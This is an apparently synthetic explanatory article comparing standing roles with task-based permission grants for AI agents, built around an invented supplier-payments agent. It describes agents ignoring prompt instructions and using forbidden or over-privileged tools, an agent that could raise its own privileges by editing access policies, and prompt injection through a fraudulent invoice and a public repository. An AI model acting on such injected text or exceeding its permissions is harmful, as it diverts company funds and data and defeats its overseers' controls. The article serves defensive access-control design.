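# Role-based access control for AI agents: baselines, separation of duties and role engineering

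## Roles, permissions and AI agents: the basic ideas

Role-based access control is a way of deciding who may do what in a computer system. A permission is the right to perform one operation on one kind of resource, such as reading invoices or approving payments. A role is a named set of permissions that matches a job in an organisation, such as bank teller or pharmacist. An administrator defines the roles and assigns people to them, instead of giving people permissions one at a time.

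Organisations designed their roles for employees, but they now give some of that work to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools, which are functions it can call, such as reading a file or sending an email. An agent needs permissions to do anything useful, and the obvious source is the existing role for the job. Whether an agent should be given that role depends on how roles work and how agents differ from employees.

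### Where roles came from

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave the first formal description of role-based access control in *Role-Based Access Controls*. They criticized discretionary access control, which lets users decide who else may use the files they control. Most people then thought this method was right for business, but Ferraiolo and Kuhn argued that the information employees work with mostly belongs to the company. A hospital, for example, wants its doctors to prescribe medicine but doesn't want them to be able to pass that right on to nurses.

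A more mundane problem, the work of administering permissions, probably did more to spread the idea. NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, an archived project history, reports that administrators usually wrote a separate access list for each user, which was expensive and prone to error. Thirty clerks with the same four permissions would need 120 entries. With a role, they need only 34, thirty for the memberships and four for the permissions. When a clerk leaves, the administrator deletes one membership instead of four entries.

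*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) turned the idea into a family of models, from a minimal model to versions with hierarchies and constraints. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) merged the competing vocabularies into a draft standard. The American National Standards Institute adopted the NIST model in February 2004. According to an analysis that NIST cites, most users in enterprises of 500 or more people were working under role-based control by 2010.

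In their 1992 paper, Ferraiolo and Kuhn attached whole transactions to roles, where older systems had controlled raw access to files. A teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different procedures. This approach matters again now that software calls tools. A tool that drafts a payment is at the same level as one of their transactions, so a role can include it or leave it out.

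### An invented example: the supplier-payments agent

In this invented example, a company that buys from several hundred suppliers wants an AI agent to take in their invoices, compare them with its orders, and get the correct ones paid. The company's accounts system has ten permissions.

| Permission | What it allows | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice | Open any invoice a supplier has sent | Reads only |
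| Read supplier record | See a supplier's address, contacts and bank details | Reads only |
| Read purchase order | See what the company ordered and at what price | Reads only |
| Create supplier | Add a new payee to the system | High-risk |
| Change supplier bank details | Alter the account that receives a supplier's money | High-risk |
| Draft payment | Prepare a payment for approval | High-risk |
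| Approve payment | Mark a drafted payment as correct | High-risk |
| Release payment | Send the money | High-risk |
| Email outside the company | Send any text or file to any address | High-risk |
| Export ledger | Copy the company's full accounts to a file | High-risk |

Each of the seven high-risk permissions lets its holder move money, prepare for it to be moved, or send information outside the company. The three reading permissions allow none of this by themselves, although they give access to confidential supplier records.

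### The model

Sandhu and colleagues build the model from sets. *U* is the set of users, *R* the set of roles and *P* the set of permissions. Two relations connect them:

*UA* ⊆ *U* × *R*

*PA* ⊆ *P* × *R*

*UA*, the user assignment, is a collection of user-role pairs. If it contains (Maria, payment clerk), then Maria is a member of the payment clerk role. *PA*, the permission assignment, pairs permissions with roles in the same way. A user may have many roles and a role may have many users, and the same holds for permissions and roles. No relation links *U* directly to *P*, so users get permissions only through roles. An auditor who wants to know why Maria can draft payments therefore only has to check her roles and their permissions.

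People do not need all their roles all the time, and the model allows for this with a set of sessions, *S*. Each session *s* belongs to one user, who switches on some of the roles that *UA* gives them. With *roles*(*s*) for the active roles, the permissions available in the session are

*permissions*(*s*) = ⋃ { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* }, taken over every *r* in *roles*(*s*).

A session has every permission that at least one of its active roles contains. Suppose the payment clerk role contains the three reading permissions and "draft payment", while the supplier clerk role contains the three reading permissions, "create supplier" and "change supplier bank details". Maria belongs to both. With only the payment clerk role active, she has four permissions. With both active, she has six, and she can create a fake supplier and draft a payment to it in the same session. A company can forbid such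 combinations by adding constraints to the model. The best known is separation of duties, the rule that no party may complete a sensitive operation alone.

Maria's two roles both include the same three reading permissions, and a role hierarchy removes this repetition. A role hierarchy is a partial order on *R*, written ≥, in which a senior role inherits every permission of the roles below it. Inheritance passes through a chain of any length, and no two different roles may inherit from each other. The company can put the three reading permissions into an "accounts reader" role and place the two clerk roles above it. If it later adds "read delivery note" to accounts reader, both clerk roles gain that permission at once, as does any other role above accounts reader, including one that somebody has assigned to an agent and forgotten.

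Role membership is necessary for acting but may not be sufficient. Ferraiolo and Kuhn worded their rules with "only if" so that further restrictions could, for example, deny a trainee in the supervisor role some of that role's permissions. The model also does not control the order of operations. A purchase request must pass through several steps before it becomes a purchase order, and Sandhu and colleagues leave the control of such sequences to a separate mechanism built on top of role-based access control.

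The main alternative to role-based access control is attribute-based access control, which decides each request by rules about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. For example, a company can permit payments below a certain sum during office hours without creating a role for them. NIST says such rules can be easy to set up but complex to manage.

### Least privilege

Roles are a way to apply an older principle, least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted on the web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*. Ferraiolo and Kuhn broke this into three steps: identify the user's job, determine the minimum set of privileges it requires, and confine the user to that set. Their reason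 was that people cannot use a permission they lack to get round the organisation's policy.

Roles can express least privilege but don't guarantee it: Sandhu and colleagues note that a security officer can configure roles that violate the principle, and nothing in the model prevents this. In practice, excess permissions are normal. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting service GitHub, of which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Much of this excess does no visible harm because the people and scripts that hold it never use it, but that is less reassuring when the holder is an agent.

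### What an agent changes

In principle, an agent fits the model unchanged. Sandhu and colleagues defined a user as a human being, but noted that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". Ferraiolo and colleagues made the same point in 2001 but limited their definition to people for simplicity. An administrator only has to add the payments agent to *U* and a pair to *UA*.

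The difficulty is that the new member of *U* chooses its own steps, whereas an ordinary payments program runs the steps its developer wrote. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent works out its steps as it goes, from text that mixes instructions with outside information. Two routes to the same goal can require quite different permissions. If the payments agent finds an invoice that does not match its purchase order, it could leave the invoice for a person, email the supplier with a question, or decide that the supplier record is out of date and change it. The request to clear the week's invoices does not specify which of these it should do.

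*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and an analyst can check the list against the code. An agent has no such code to check, only a request in ordinary language, and the next request may be different. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's three steps start from knowing what the job is, which is hard to establish in advance for an agent.

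Many deployments connect the agent to every available tool. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes giving the model all of them in one flat list as a common baseline. The Model Context Protocol, the leading standard for connecting models to tools, does not prevent this. Zhou and Zhang note that it covers authentication and coarse limits on access. According to *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), however, it has no built-in way to restrict an agent's tools by identity or role, and a single agent may have hundreds of tools. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a broad access token. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two tools, both read-only.

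Telling the agent not to use the other tools does not reliably stop it. *Prompts Don't Protect* tested three models on 200 tasks in which the most suitable tool was a forbidden one. With no guidance, the models chose the forbidden tool in 48% to 68.5% of cases. With an explicit list of allowed tools in the prompt, the rate still reached 37% for one model. The tasks were designed to make the forbidden tool attractive, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. They do show that a model can disregard an instruction in its prompt, whereas withholding permission for a tool blocks its use.

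Agents also choose overly powerful tools when nobody encourages them to. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice between tools and found that most of them often picked a more powerful one than the task required, and did so more after a tool had failed. Parkinson and colleagues report that across 544 scenarios, six of eleven agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. An agent sees an unused tool's description on every task, whereas a clerk may well forget about an unused permission.

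### Prompt injection

The more serious danger is prompt injection, in which outsiders hide instructions in material an agent reads to divert it from its task. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack on the GitHub set-up above, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token that only allowed the agent to read the one relevant repository would have prevented this, but it would not have let the agent repair code if that was the user's next task.

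An attacker could hide instructions for the payments agent in an invoice. In small print, the attacker could claim that the supplier has changed banks and ask for the new account to go on file before payment. If the agent believes this and holds "change supplier bank details" along with the permissions to draft, approve and release payments, it can send money to the attacker. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, states that anyone who manipulates an agent gains the union of all its tools' capabilities, which is the same union as in the session formula.

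Better training reduces the problem but is unlikely to remove it, because agents are vulnerable for the same reason they are useful, which is that they adjust their tasks in response to what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is summarising a reported software fault, finds that it depends on another, and sensibly summarises both. An injected instruction changes the task in the same way, and the model cannot reliably tell who wrote which text. If a model refuses improper requests 99% of the time, an attacker can still look for the 1% it accepts.

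In the original RBAC model, the user decides which roles to activate in a session, and a careful employee keeps a powerful role off until it is needed. If an agent makes that decision, anyone who manipulates the agent can control it too. Something outside the language model therefore has to control which of the agent's roles are active.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent reaches other systems through an account. It can have its own account, called an agent identity, to which an administrator assigns roles, or it can act on behalf of a user with that person's permissions. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* describes both, calling the first autonomous access and the second delegated access. With delegated access, according to Microsoft's *Agent identity*, the agent can reach only resources that the user is authorised for and has consented to.

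Whether an agent runs under its own account or on behalf of a user determines which roles apply. If the payments agent runs overnight under its own account, its permissions depend on the pairs in *UA* that name the agent. If it works on behalf of Maria, they depend on her roles and on how much of them she delegates. The same agent could have many more permissions when doing the same task for the finance director.

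Acting on behalf of a user also differs from impersonating one. An agent that impersonates a user presents the user's own access token, the digital pass that a service checks, and the service cannot tell the two apart. Logs then record the agent's actions as the user's, as South (2025) warns in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards. If Maria's account releases a fraudulent payment, nobody can tell from the log whether she did it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a remedy in which the agent presents its own credential together with the user's token, and an authorisation server issues a new token that names the user in one field and the agent in another. Every later service can then see who gave the authority and who acted on it.

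Some agents switch between the two arrangements, working alone for part of the day and for a particular person for the rest, and South counts these hybrids among the unsolved problems. Standards work is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from February 2026, describes a NIST project. The project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments.

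## The case for giving an agent a standing role

Supporters of standing roles argue that an agent's job outlasts any single task. The payments agent will have more invoices to clear tomorrow, and the company will still need to handle them next year, perhaps with a newer model. Nobody can list an agent's steps in advance, but the company can decide which kinds of action belong to the job. For example, handling supplier invoices requires reading them but not exporting the ledger. With a standing role, the company records that decision once and applies it to every task.

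### A limit outside the model

The main security argument for a role is that its limits don't depend on what the model reads or writes. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) applies this argument to a design called plan-then-execute. One language model, the planner, writes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside material. A second component, the executor, then carries out the plan and receives only the tool the current step needs. While adding up a total, for example, it has a calculator but can't access the email tool it will use in the next step.

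These restrictions come from the plan, and a plan can contain mistakes. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore propose a role as a second, more durable limit. An agent in the role "DataReader" could not write data or send messages even if its plan included those steps. They call the general approach architectural containment, in which the designer assumes that an attacker may take control of the model and relies on the surrounding software to limit the damage. If the payments agent's role lacks the "change supplier bank details" permission, the accounts system rejects such a change even when a fraudulent invoice has misled the model into attempting it.

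The limit's independence depends on who assigns the role. In Del Rosario and colleagues' sketch, the planner picks a role for each agent while writing the plan. The planner has not yet read the invoices, so instructions hidden in them can't influence its choice, but it is a language model and can still pick the wrong role. Having an administrator assign the role beforehand removes that risk.

Careless configuration is another reason to give an agent a standing role. In CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, a developer can give an agent a list of tools and give each task a shorter list that replaces it. If the developer leaves out the task's list, the agent gets every tool on its own list. Del Rosario and colleagues noted in 2025 that CrewAI did not yet have roles in the access-control sense. A role would at least limit the access an agent could get through a badly written task.

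Supporters also argue that roles make agents accountable. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft advises companies to give every agent its own identity, a named human owner and a written statement of what it may do and why. The guidance describes incident investigations that stall because the logs show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the action, or under what role. Microsoft therefore wants each log entry to include the agent's identity, the role in use, the resource, the action and any user the agent was working for. An auditor can then compare what the payments agent did with a limit set before it acted. With permissions granted task by task, auditors can make the same comparison only if the system records every grant, and reviewers have many more sets of permissions to check.

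A standing role can also reduce how often an agent has to ask people for permission. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns of consent fatigue, in which users who receive constant requests from an agent start clicking "allow" without reading them. If Maria had to approve every invoice the payments agent wanted to open, she would soon stop reading the requests and might miss one that mattered. If the agent's role already lets it read invoices, she only has to consider requests for something more. NIST does not draw this conclusion about roles, and software could also reduce the requests by granting harmless permissions automatically for each task.

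### Baseline and ceiling

Supporters of standing roles use the term in two ways. Some mean a baseline, the permissions an agent holds at all times without further approval. Others mean a ceiling, the most permissions an agent can be granted for any task.

Microsoft recommends giving an agent one stable identity and a minimal baseline role. When a workflow needs more permissions, the agent receives just-in-time elevation, a temporary grant that expires when the work is done. Only the extra permissions expire, so the company doesn't have to create a new identity for every task. High-impact actions such as deleting or exporting data require further approval.

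AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* advises administrators to attach a permission boundary to the agent's role. The agent cannot exceed this boundary even if somebody later changes the role's own policies. Without it, AWS warns, an agent that can edit access policies could raise its own privileges. Within the boundary, the system issues temporary credentials for each task, with a session policy that limits them to what the task requires. The credentials expire after 15 to 60 minutes. Del Rosario and colleagues also use roles as an "upper bound of access" that the plan narrows for each step.

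The two ideas fit into one formula. Let *B* be the baseline, *C* the ceiling and *G*(*t*) the temporary grants in force at time *t*. The agent's permissions at that time are

*held*(*t*) = (*B* ∪ *G*(*t*)) ∩ *C*

If the baseline *B* lies within the ceiling *C*, the agent always holds at least *B* and never more than *C*. If a company uses only a ceiling, *B* is empty and every permission comes from a grant for a particular task. If it uses only a baseline, there is no *C*, so only the approval process limits the grants.

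The three reading permissions are a sensible baseline for the payments agent. The ceiling could add "draft payment" and "email outside the company", since the agent sometimes has to ask a supplier about an invoice. Under Microsoft's scheme, the agent starts with the baseline. When an invoice matches its purchase order, the access system adds "draft payment", then withdraws it once the draft is complete. Under AWS's scheme, the role allows all five permissions, but the credentials for comparing invoices cover only reading, and the agent receives new ones when it has a payment to draft.

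When everything works, the agent has almost the same permissions under both schemes, but the schemes fail differently. If the software that grants elevation breaks down, an agent with a baseline can still read invoices but cannot draft payments, so suppliers wait for their money. If the software that narrows each session breaks down and hands over the full role, an agent with only a ceiling has all five permissions at once. If the agent has a baseline but no ceiling, a malicious invoice could prompt it to request "release payment", and a hurried manager could approve the request. With a ceiling, that approval would have no effect, because "release payment" lies outside *C*.

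A company can therefore use both, and AWS recommends just-in-time access for elevated permissions alongside its boundaries. As with the choice of active roles, something outside the model must decide whether to elevate permissions, or the small baseline protects very little.

Both companies also acknowledge that standing roles tend to grow. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it is quick to set up. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, they add more access than it needs instead of redesigning the role, for instance by separating reading from writing. AWS describes teams that widen an agent's permissions whenever it hits an access error and never remove the added permissions. Elevation can be abused in the same way, because the agent keeps its extra access if a temporary grant has no expiry date.

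Even a small set of permissions can include a dangerous combination. Microsoft warns that an agent's access to each of several systems may look harmless, while the combined access allows actions that nobody meant to authorise. The payments agent needs to read supplier records and sometimes send email. With both permissions, it can send a supplier's bank details to a stranger. The company could remove this risk by restricting the agent's emails to addresses already on the supplier's record, but a plain list of permissions can't include that condition.

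### The intersection rule

When an agent works for a particular person, that person's rights provide another limit. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe how a system at Microsoft combines the two. The agent presents its own identity, the user's token and details of the current run, and the system allows only what all three permit. With *A* for the permissions in the agent's role, *D* for the rights of the delegating user and *X* for what the context of the run allows, effective access is

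*E* = *A* ∩ *D* ∩ *X*

In the session formula, every additional role can only add permissions. Here every additional condition can only remove them.

Suppose Maria, who holds both clerk roles, asks the payments agent to compare this week's invoices with the orders and email suppliers about any differences. She does not want it to prepare payments yet. The agent's role contains the five permissions in its ceiling.

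| Permission | In the agent's role? | Does Maria hold it? | Does this run allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three reading permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Draft payment | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Email outside the company | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Create supplier, change supplier bank details | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Approve payment, release payment, export ledger | No | No | No | Refused |

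Maria cannot use the agent to send email that she has no right to send herself, so she has to pass the differences to a colleague. If the finance director, who holds all ten permissions, makes the same request, the agent can send the emails. It still cannot release payments or export the ledger, because the director's rights don't enlarge the agent's role. Without the rule, an attacker who took over an agent working for the director could use all ten permissions.

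The rule causes problems when no user is present. Malik and colleagues hold that an agent should never have authority of its own, and their system requires the delegating person to have an active session. They list this requirement as a limitation because it can leave an agent unable to deal with an incident after hours. The payments agent would have the same problem overnight. If the system treats the missing user as someone with no rights, *D* is empty and so is *E*. If it leaves *D* out of the formula, the agent can work, but only its role and the context of the run restrict it.

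Guidance from Microsoft and AWS permits the second option. AWS adds the user's identity only when the agent is acting for a user, and Microsoft's list of log fields includes the user "if applicable". A standing role matters most when the agent is not acting for a user.

### Eight months at a cloud provider

Malik and colleagues provide unusually detailed evidence from a working system that controls more than 20 specialised agents. The agents help run a major cloud provider's network across hundreds of datacentres, using more than 30 tools and services, and 123 people also use the system. A wrong setting on one network device can spread and cause a regional outage, so the designers wanted agents to diagnose faults without being able to cause them.

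The system checks each tool call against five layers of permissions, and any layer can refuse it.

| Layer | Example from the network | Equivalent for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The caller must belong to a security group | The agent's account must belong to the finance group |
| Tool | The agent can reach the service that maps the network but not the one that controls devices | It can reach the accounts system but not the payroll system |
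| Function | It can look up a device but not change its configuration | It can draft a payment but not release one |
| Parameter | It cannot enter an environment name that begins with "prod" | It can email only addresses on the supplier's record |
| Execution context | It can act only during an active incident, on at most ten devices | It can act only during the weekly payment run, on at most 50 invoices |

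The first three layers resemble an ordinary role divided into finer parts. The parameter layer adds conditions that a plain list of permissions lacks. Malik and colleagues consider it essential because an agent with unrestricted use of a harmless-looking query could map the entire network. The parameter layer works by matching patterns in text, so it cannot express every rule about what a request means. The five checks take 3.2 milliseconds on average, so they barely slow the agents down.

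The system also hides unavailable tools from the model, but agents still regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because they hallucinated capabilities. Malik and colleagues conclude that a system must refuse everything it has not expressly allowed.

Agents can read from the core platform and network devices but cannot write to either. They can write to less critical services, such as monitoring and software development, if the tool's rules permit it. When an agent decides that a device needs a change, it passes the work to one of more than 60 playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. The playbooks hold the write permissions that the agents lack. Elevated access for configuration changes lasts at most eight hours, and agents benefit from it only through a playbook. Some production changes need approval from several people, and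 an agent cannot start that process.

The arrangement resembles the transactions that Ferraiolo and Kuhn attached to roles in 1992. The company could replace the payments agent's "draft payment" permission with permission to start a playbook that checks the invoice against the order, confirms that the bank account is the one on file and then drafts the payment. A malicious invoice could still cause the agent to start the playbook at the wrong moment, but it could not make the playbook skip a check. This makes the agent less flexible, because it can only make changes that somebody has already written a playbook for.

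Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes over eight months. The system blocked all 47 attempts they detected to gain higher privileges. It also wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. At the reported 450 agent operations a day, that comes to one or two wrong refusals daily across all the agents, which seems tolerable if the figure is right.

These results show that agents can do useful work under strict limits, since they resolved more than 1,400 operational tasks in the period. The results are weaker evidence that the limits prevented harm. Malik and colleagues work for Microsoft and assess their own system, and they have no comparison group of agents with broader or narrower permissions. The count of "unauthorised" writes includes only those that the rules forbid, so it would miss a damaging change that the rules allowed. The 47 attempts include only those that somebody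 detected, and the researchers do not separate attacks from an agent's own mistakes.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Its abstract refers to "thousands of operations daily" for agents and playbooks together, but its results table gives 450 a day for the agents. The playbooks ran only 1,474 times in the measurement period, so they could make up the difference only if each run counts as many operations. Refusals became less frequent over time, which Malik and colleagues attribute to agents learning their boundaries. Refusals would also have declined if teams had widened the agents' permissions after each one, the habit that AWS warns against.

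For the first three months of the deployment, a central team managed the rules. From the fourth month, the team responsible for each tool kept its own rules in a file, and a reviewer had to approve every change. The median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. No tools stayed under central control for comparison, so part of the improvement may have come from growing experience with the new system. The faster process also depends on each team knowing enough about security to write good rules, which Malik and colleagues list as a limitation of the system.

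Speed matters when correcting a standing role, because a week's delay encourages people to make the role too broad at the start. In the payments example, the accounts team would own the rules for drafting payments, and the IT team would own the rules for email. Central restrictions that neither team can override would still apply to both.

### NIST's work in 2026

NIST has published several documents on agent identity and authorisation in 2026, but no finished guidelines on roles for agents. In their February draft, Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or change with each task. Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk scheduled for 10 November. The planned demonstration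 project will focus on agents inside organisations and exclude those from untrusted outside sources.

NIST comes closest to taking a position in its August blog post, which draws on those responses. It wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. This supports the first half of the case for a standing role, that an agent should have a lasting identity that someone can hold to account. NIST is much less favourable to lasting permissions. It lists broad role-based permissions among the problems that organisations have never solved, and expects agents to make these problems worse because agents work faster than people and try unexpected routes to a goal. It favours just-in-time access and "least standing privilege", which are compatible with Microsoft's minimal baseline but not with giving an agent a clerk's whole role.

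NIST also objects to long-lived credentials, which are easy to confuse with long-lived roles. A service often accepts an access token from whoever presents it, so a thief who copies the payments agent's token can use the agent's permissions until the token expires. The company can keep the role for years and still replace the token every hour. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting such tokens.

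*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the blog series, appeared on 27 October. NIST had announced it as an account of the principles that durable agent systems need. The choice of technical standards remains open. The February draft proposed several candidates, including OAuth, which issues access tokens, and Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based standard that can update its rules in response to events. It did not list the role-based standard that NIST had helped to write.

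## The case for granting permissions by task instead

Supporters of task-based access control want to give an agent only the permissions for its current task and withdraw them when the task ends. The idea is nearly as old as the formal model of roles. *Towards a task-based paradigm for flexible and adaptable access control* (Thomas and Sandhu, 1993) proposed controlling access by task, not by individual user and resource. *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (Thomas and Sandhu, 1997) developed the proposal into a family of models. By then Sandhu had also helped write the standard models of roles, which most companies adopted instead.

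### Work without a job title

Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that roles were a compromise. Changing an employee's permissions for every task would have taken too much staff time, so companies gave each employee every permission the job might require. An agent's task arrives as text, which software can read to work out the permissions in milliseconds. The compromise is therefore no longer necessary, and it leaves every permission in an agent's standing role exposed during tasks that don't use it.

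Cisco, the network equipment company, goes further and says that agents have no job title or home department, only their current task. In its example, an agent has to buy a laptop for a new employee. With the employee's permissions, the agent can't complete the purchase because it can't see the budget or use the purchasing tools. With the finance manager's role, it can buy the laptop, but it can also read payroll data, confidential forecasts and supplier contracts.

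Both of these roles were designed for people. The company could write a third for an agent that buys laptops, which would work if the agent did little else. If the same agent also books travel and closes customer accounts, the company needs either a role for each kind of work or one role that covers everything. Separate roles can lead to role explosion, in which the number of roles grows until nobody can review them, and a single role brings back the excess permissions. Cisco's objection is therefore strong for general-purpose assistants and much weaker for the payments agent, which has something close to a job title.

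*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) raises a deeper objection, that role-based control assumed a program running under a role would behave as the role's designers expected. An agent chooses its own steps, so it "writes what the role means". Two payments agents with identical roles could handle a disputed invoice in different ways, and the role would permit both. An agent with a task grant still chooses its own steps, but it has fewer permissions to use.

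### The formal model

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), who also work at Cisco, set out the basic model in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*. For a task *k*, let *tools*(*k*) be the set of tools the task needs, and let *ops*(*k*, *s*) be the operations it needs on a particular tool *s*. The agent's permissions for the task are

*grant*(*k*) = { (*s*, *o*) : *s* ∈ *tools*(*k*), *o* ∈ *ops*(*k*, *s*) }

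The grant takes effect when the task starts and expires when it ends. In the earlier formula for baselines and ceilings, the baseline *B* is empty, so the agent has no permissions between tasks.

Suppose the payments agent has two tasks. One is to pay an invoice that matches its purchase order, and the other is to ask a supplier about an invoice that doesn't match.

| Permission | Standing role with five permissions | Pay a matching invoice | Query a mismatched invoice |
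|---|---|---|---|
| The three reading permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft payment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email outside the company | Yes | No | Yes |

Each task needs four of the five permissions. If a malicious invoice takes over the agent during the first task, the agent can't email anyone, and during the second it can't draft a payment. This works only if each task has its own credentials, because an agent that runs both tasks at once under a single set has all five permissions.

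Fleming and colleagues divide enforcement among three components. An authorisation service determines which permissions to grant, a token service writes them into a short-lived signed token, and a checkpoint in front of each tool refuses any call that the token doesn't cover.

A list of tools and operations still doesn't limit amounts or recipients. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an ordinary OAuth scope can let an agent call a transfer function but can't restrict it to sending $100 to Bob. The paper's alternative uses a language model once, at the start, to translate the task into precise rules. Ordinary code then makes every check, and the same request always gets the same answer.

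A precise permission can also become broader before it reaches the tool. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential for "may send mail" only. The mail service confirms that the credential is genuine and lets the agent write to anybody. Similarly, permission to draft a payment of $2,300 for one invoice could turn into permission to draft payments, which the standing role already allowed.

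### Who decides what a task needs

The simplest method is a table that lists the permissions for each known task. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) uses a version in which researchers review the permitted actions and resources for every task, and the model cannot write or extend them. When the service refuses a call, it notifies the agent, which can look for another way to do the work. Such a table is predictable, but its writer may include too many permissions, and it has no entries for unforeseen tasks. Fleming and colleagues consider this lack of entries the main weakness of the traditional model, because agents keep producing new tasks. The payments agent has only a few recurring tasks, so a table would suit it well. It would work much like a set of small roles that software outside the model switches on and off.

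A classifier can handle tasks that are missing from the table. Noyan trained a small language model to read a task description and estimate how likely the task is to need each of 15 permissions. The system grants a permission if the estimate passes a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions. The recommended thresholds are 0.8 for high-risk permissions, 0.6 for medium-risk and 0.4 for low-risk. Raising them exposes fewer unnecessary permissions but causes more tasks to fail or wait for a person. Some mistakes occur because a permission is too broad. For example, a single permission to read the database covers both harmless and confidential records, so no classifier can use it to grant access to only the harmless ones.

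Fleming and colleagues instead use a large language model as a judge. It receives the agent's goal, a list of tools with a risk score for each, and fixed principles such as preferring read-only access. The judge then writes the grant, takes the highest risk score among the tools as the task's score, and estimates its uncertainty. One way to estimate uncertainty is to run the judge several times and measure how much its answers differ. If the task's risk score or the uncertainty exceeds its limit, the request goes to a security officer.

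Fleming and colleagues illustrate this with two invented cases. In the first, an agent needs a firewall tool to isolate a compromised database. The tool's risk score is 9.5 out of 10 and the judge's uncertainty is 0.75. Both exceed their limits, 8.0 and 0.6, so a person has to approve. In the second, an agent needs to post a daily count of sales leads. The risk score is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the system approves the request automatically. Fleming and colleagues report no experiments, and they leave open whether a judge's stated uncertainty would match how often it is wrong. If a judge granted write access for a read-only job and reported low uncertainty, its decision would pass the uncertainty test.

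Even a judge that makes no mistakes can grant too much if the agent has chosen a bad plan. The payments agent could compare invoices with orders one by one inside the accounts system, or it could export the ledger to an outside analysis service. The second plan really does need "export ledger", so a judge that lists what the plan requires will include it. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first for a plan that fits the permissions it already has. If *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions that plan *π* requires and *G* is the current grant, the agent should choose an adequate plan for which

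*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

The agent should only ask for more permissions, offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify the task if it finds none. An agent may also need to explore before it can plan, so Zhou and Zhang suggest granting limited access for that first and deciding on other permissions afterwards.

### Manipulated task descriptions

Classifiers and judges both rely on a task description, which an attacker may be able to influence. Noyan concedes that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". The classifier reads the description before the agent starts work, so instructions the agent encounters later can't change the grant. That helps less if the description itself comes from outside, for example when a supplier's email automatically becomes a task.

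Fleming and colleagues' design is riskier because the agent submits its own goal to the judge. If the payments agent believes a malicious invoice claiming that a supplier has changed banks, it might request permission to "update the supplier's bank details before payment". Clerks routinely do this for legitimate reasons, and the judge would see nothing suspicious in the wording. If the operation had a high risk score, the request might go to a person, but they would see the same plausible wording.

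The best reply from supporters of standing roles is that an agent whose role lacks the "change supplier bank details" permission can't make that change, however anyone words the task. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) likewise calls instructions in ordinary language an incomplete way to limit an agent. It recommends translating them into structured permissions that people can inspect and track for changes.

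Most supporters of task grants accept this reply and keep roles as well. Noyan's system grants a permission only if it lies within the department's role, the classifier classifies it as necessary and no rule forbids the combination. Cisco also says its approach adds to roles rather than replacing them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which permissions an agent should hold between tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine work that is low-stakes and easy to reverse, and temporary grants for anything sensitive. The payments agent could then read purchase orders at any time but would need a task to see a supplier's bank details.

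### Permitted steps that add up to a leak

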